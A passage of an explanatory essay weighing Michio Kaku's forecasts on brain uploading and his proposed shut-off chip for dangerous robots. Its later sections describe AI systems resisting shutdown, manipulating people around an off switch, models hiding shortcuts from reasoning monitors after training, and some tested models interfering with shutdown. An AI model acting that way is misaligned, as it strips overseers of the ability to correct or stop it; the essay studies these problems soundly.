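Kaku tended to treat three separate questions about uploading as one: whether anyone can scan a brain in enough detail, whether the copy would run, and whether it would be the same person.

The largest brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete map of its brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Neural networks traced the cells through stacks of microscope images, and human experts spent years checking them. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain call modelling it "out of reach".

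Researchers have so far mapped only small samples of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and one of a similar piece of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Experts had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

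In 2020, the brain-mapping record was half a fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. If the record kept growing at the rate it has since then, it would reach the human brain around 2068. Kaku's midcentury date for a brain backup therefore looks early, though this estimate rests on only two data points and better tracing software could change it.

These methods also require a dead brain. Technicians fix it with chemicals, cut it into slices less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and photograph each slice. Nobody can stay awake while their brain is mapped this way, as the person does in the 2010 clip, or make a backup and go on living.

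### Running the copy

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from a real fly's connectome. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world activate the model's sensory neurons, and a few of its output neurons steer the body. The model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

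The company acknowledges that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and that the visual system runs but has little effect on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing, so this fly lacks the ability that Kaku thought would be hardest to copy.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same kind of virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome. The team used machine learning to connect the worm's roughly 300 neurons to the fly's legs, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's connectome can make a virtual fly walk, lifelike walking is very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 emulation report, accepted that his fly was "not a full blown copy".

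Better evidence comes from predictions that researchers can check in living animals. Models built from the fly connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But scientists have had a worm connectome since 1986, and worm models still reproduce only certain behaviours. More computing power alone won't fix this, because groups have already run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. They lack data on how the real neurons behave, and no one has yet recorded individual firings from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

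The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about its feasibility and use. A model trained on recordings could help medicine but still be closer to Kaku's tape recorder than to an upload.

### Would it be you?

In an analysis first published in 2010, Chalmers argues that even if the scan and the copy both work, the safest way to upload a mind is gradually, much as Kaku described.

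Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month by silicon that behaves exactly like the tissue it replaces, until after 100 months he is all silicon. If Dave's experience vanished suddenly, a single tiny replacement would have switched it off, and if it faded gradually, he would have been half-conscious for a time while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that Dave stays conscious throughout.

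That doesn't yet show that he is still Dave, so Chalmers adds that replacing 1 percent of a brain seems too small a change to turn one person into another. If Dave survives each month's replacement, he survives all 100. If he is also awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness, that is strong evidence that he is still the same person. The same reasoning applies if the process takes hours, as in Kaku's version.

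A critic can reply that small losses add up, just as pulling out a man's hairs one by one eventually makes him bald. Dave might survive almost completely each month but hardly at all by the end. Chalmers answers that our brains already replace their matter over the years, and we don't think this slowly kills us. His answer works only if replacing brain tissue with silicon is no different from replacing the atoms in a cell. Someone who thinks a person is a living organism will say that ordinary renewal keeps the organism alive, while Dave's operation kills it.

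Copying is harder to defend. If a scan leaves Dave unharmed and creates a digital copy of him next door, most people would say that the original man is still Dave, and it is hard to see how killing him would turn the copy into him. Kaku's clone and his tape recorder both raise this problem. Philosophers disagree about such cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31 percent thought the person would die.

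The 2014 backup is also a copy. Kaku began in 2010 with the version of uploading that has the best claim to preserve a person, but by 2014 he was promising survival through a stored map of the brain. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive even a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate to have one.

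## Would a chip that shuts off dangerous robots work?

Kaku gave the shut-off chip far less attention than uploading. In Big Think's transcript of the 2010 interview, he says monkeys make their own plans and "don't have to listen to you". Once robots reach the level of monkeys, he wants a chip in their brains "to shut them off if they get murderous thoughts".

Kaku kept returning to the idea, but the details changed. In 2014 he told Cosmos that the chip would be a "failsafe button" for monkey-like robots that "start to get too intelligent for their own good". He proposed it again in a 2018 Big Think video about a dispute between Elon Musk, who had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Mark Zuckerberg, who expected it to make society richer. Kaku thought Zuckerberg was right in the short term and Musk in the long term, and that the danger would begin when robots became self-aware.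 *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from his book *The Future of Humanity*, explains that a self-aware robot might set its own goals and realize that they conflict with ours. He also recommended the chip to Reddit users in 2018, again for robots with murderous thoughts.

These versions don't clearly separate when to install the chip from what should trigger it. In 2010 Kaku proposed installing it once robots could plan, and having a murderous thought trigger it. In 2014 intelligence itself seemed to be the trigger, so a clever robot that meant no harm would be shut off too. The 2014 device also sounds like a button that a person presses, while the 2010 chip acts by itself. Engineers might use self-awareness, the turning point he chose in 2018, to decide when to start worrying, but they would still have to decide what the chip should detect.

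Kaku's theory of consciousness also conflicts with his reason for choosing monkeys. He thought monkey-level robots would be dangerous because monkeys plan, but according to the theory he published in 2014, only humans plan for the future. If animals live only in the present, as he still held in 2018, a robot with a monkey's mind might grab a weapon but could not plan a revolt. Kaku could reply that monkeys plan a few minutes ahead, and that this is enough time to kill someone. His 2010 remark is probably closer to the truth about animals than his theory, since even scrub jays store food for a morning when they expect no breakfast.

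Machines can also plan without being self-aware. Kaku himself noted that DeepMind's Go-playing program could model the future within the game, but he did not think it knew it was a machine.

### Asimov's laws

Kaku said the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had advocated "something like that" with his Three Laws, which first appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey humans unless that would break the first. Under the third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

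Kaku's chip only loosely resembles Asimov's laws. Asimov's robots apply the laws in every decision, so a robot that works properly never chooses murder. Kaku's chip doesn't change the robot's goals, and shuts the robot off only when it detects murderous thoughts. But the chip can cut the power without the robot's agreement, while a robot that follows Asimov's laws may refuse an order to switch off. It has to refuse if it believes people will come to harm without it, because the first law, which protects people, outranks the second, which requires obedience. Asimov explored consequences like this in stories such as "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which the machines that run the world's economy quietly take charge of humanity to protect it. Kaku's chip would not have stopped them, because they had no murderous thoughts.

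To work, the chip has to recognize a dangerous thought and stop the machine in time. The machine must also have no reason to disable the chip.

### Recognizing a murderous thought

Murderous thoughts would presumably be rare, so even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, chips examine 10 million episodes of robot thinking, 10 of which are dangerous. They detect 99 percent of the dangerous episodes and raise a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. They would catch about 10 real cases but also shut off robots in about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one shut-off in a thousand would be justified. To make half of them justified, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

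Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robots are doing when the chip shuts them off. Preventing ten killings may justify the false alarms if each one only leaves a floor-mopping robot waiting for a technician. But if the robots are driving cars or performing surgery, the false alarms could kill more than ten people.

Murderous thoughts are also hard to define. A robot helping a novelist plot a killing has to think about murder, and so does one guarding a building by imagining how an attacker would get in. The chip would have to distinguish what a robot is considering from what it intends to do.

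A robot can do harm without having a murderous thought. Kaku told Creighton in 2018 that a future drone might have permission to kill any human form it recognized, and that after "a mistake, a short circuit" it might just keep shooting. The chip would not catch this, because a short circuit is not a thought. On a weapon, the chip would also have to ignore every killing that commanders had authorized.

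A machine can do harm even when its goal is kind. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a system programmed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It finds out whether opiates or stimulants work better, starts drugging people, and resists anyone who tries to turn it off.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, so a second program can check it for signs of trouble, which engineers could not do in 2010. But training can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a Google safety report on a small training run that had penalized a model's written reasoning. Google found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Engineers using Kaku's chip would face a similar temptation to retrain a robot until the chip stopped shutting it off,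 which might make the robot better at hiding its murderous thoughts.

### Stopping the machine in time

Cutting the power is the easy part for a robot with a single body. A circuit can do it in a fraction of a second, before a person could reach a button. The idea of cutting the power is older than Kaku's chip. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments".

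Stopping immediately isn't always safe, though. A robot that is carrying someone downstairs should put the person down first, and a car should pull over. Soares and colleagues call defining a safe shutdown a difficult problem in its own right. Each such exception also gives a murderous robot more time. Having a person check each alarm before the robot stops would catch most false alarms, but it would sacrifice the chip's main advantage, speed.

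Shutting off a robot also may not stop harm it has already set in motion, such as by cutting a car's brake lines. Kaku pictured a robot with its brain in its head, but a program can run on many computers at once. Soares and colleagues warn that a capable machine might build new machines without a shutdown button.

### Giving the machine no reason to resist

Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button. It gets harder once the machine is intelligent enough to think of disabling the button, blocking access to it or talking people out of pressing it. Kaku wanted the chip for robots that make their own plans, which is about the stage at which this problem would arise.

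A robot can achieve almost any goal better if it stays on, so it can have reason to resist being shut off even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Soares and colleagues call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite such reasons to resist.

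One way to make a machine corrigible is to reward it for shutting down. The machine earns points for doing its job if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. But the size of the shutdown reward is critical. For example, suppose the job is worth 10 points, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button, and the robot can give up 1 point to guarantee either outcome.

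| Reward for shutting down | Average if the robot behaves honestly | Best result from manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7 | 9, by hiding its faults so that nobody presses the button |
| 20 points | 15 | 19, by frightening people into pressing it |
| 10 points | 10 | 9, so manipulation doesn't pay |

Setting the two rewards equal removes both incentives, but a robot that is indifferent to being shut off has no reason to keep its button working. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible machine to repair a broken button, or at least report it, and to ensure that any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands. None of the methods they examined met all their requirements.

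They are also sceptical of simply penalizing a machine for tampering with its switch. If a toaster design burns the bread, they write, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element that fights the heating coil. A murderous robot with a restraining chip is much like that toaster, because it still has a reason to look for a way around the chip and might find one if it is intelligent enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what a human values but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

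Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because she has information about the action that the robot lacks.

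Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is less than 2 when *e* is above 0.4, so a robot facing a human who errs more than 40 percent of the time does better to act. That 40 percent is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be mistaken than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure of itself would override anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time. Sometimes that is the right choice, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

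An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But engineers can't just make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The off-switch game is part of a wider theory called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' mistakes can also remove a robot's incentive to obey. For example, if they leave the true human goal out of the possibilities the robot considers, it can become confident in a wrong one.

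The false alarms make this worse for Kaku's chip. The robot in the game defers because the human's decision carries information, but it would learn very little from a chip that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Even a robot devoted to human welfare would have a reason to remove that chip, unless a killing is at least a thousand times as bad as an interruption. A killing is surely that much worse than interrupting a robot that mops floors, but it may not be that much worse than interrupting a robot surgeon.

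An academic proposal similar to the chip makes shutdown the machine's own goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) calls this a "tripwire", because a machine that worked out how to escape human control would then switch itself off. Nobody would have to define a murderous thought. However, like the robot with the 20-point reward, such a machine has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein acknowledges this objection but argues that it is not so serious.

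In tests, current AI models usually accept shutdown, but some have interfered with it.

### The case for the chip

The chip would be useful even if it sometimes failed. Engineers often add a safety device that works when the main system doesn't, such as the brakes that stop a lift if its cable snaps. The chip would offer similar protection against a robot whose designers had given it the wrong goals. In the invented example, it would stop nearly all the dangerous robots.

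Kaku also meant the chip for robots about as intelligent as monkeys, which might not understand what it was or how to remove it. He did not expect it to work forever. *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (2018) reproduces his Reddit answer, in which he wonders what people should do in later centuries, once robots can get round even the best safeguards. The chip makes most sense as a temporary measure. But people would have to notice when robots were about to outgrow it, which is hard if machines don't gain abilities in the order of his animal ladder.

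At least one large company now shares Kaku's aim. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) requires the company's models to accept shutdown. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide its models from 2027. The code supports Kaku's goal more than his method, because Microsoft wants models that accept shutdown willingly and his chip is meant for robots that might not.

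No AI researcher is known to have replied directly to Kaku's chip proposal. Work on corrigibility and off switches is relevant to it, but grew out of a separate debate about why intelligent machines might resist shutdown.

### Friendly machines, nannies and merging

One of Kaku's other answers was *friendly AI*, the idea that engineers should design machines to be benevolent from the start. This is a more fundamental fix than the chip, since a robot that truly wants what is good for people has no reason to murder them. But as Soares and colleagues argue, programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly on the first try, so even a machine that its makers believe is friendly needs an off switch.

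Kaku's television show also featured AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of a "nanny" AI. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would watch over the world, preventing anyone from building more dangerous machines until people understood them better. In a version Goertzel published in 2011, the nanny would have to give up control within 200 years. This raises the off-switch problem on a much larger scale, because people would be relying on an extremely powerful machine to step down.

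Kaku proposed that humans merge with robots that had outgrown the chip. Otherwise, he told Cosmos in 2014, the robots could "put us in zoos and throw peanuts at us". Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots* quotes him telling Reddit users that people in the far future would decide how much to modify themselves.

The timing is a problem because Kaku would have people merge with robots after the robots had learned to evade every fail-safe, when people could no longer make them cooperate. Dean noticed this in his Cosmos profile, writing, "Let's just hope they want to be merged with." To merge on their own terms, people would have to do it while they could still switch the robots off.
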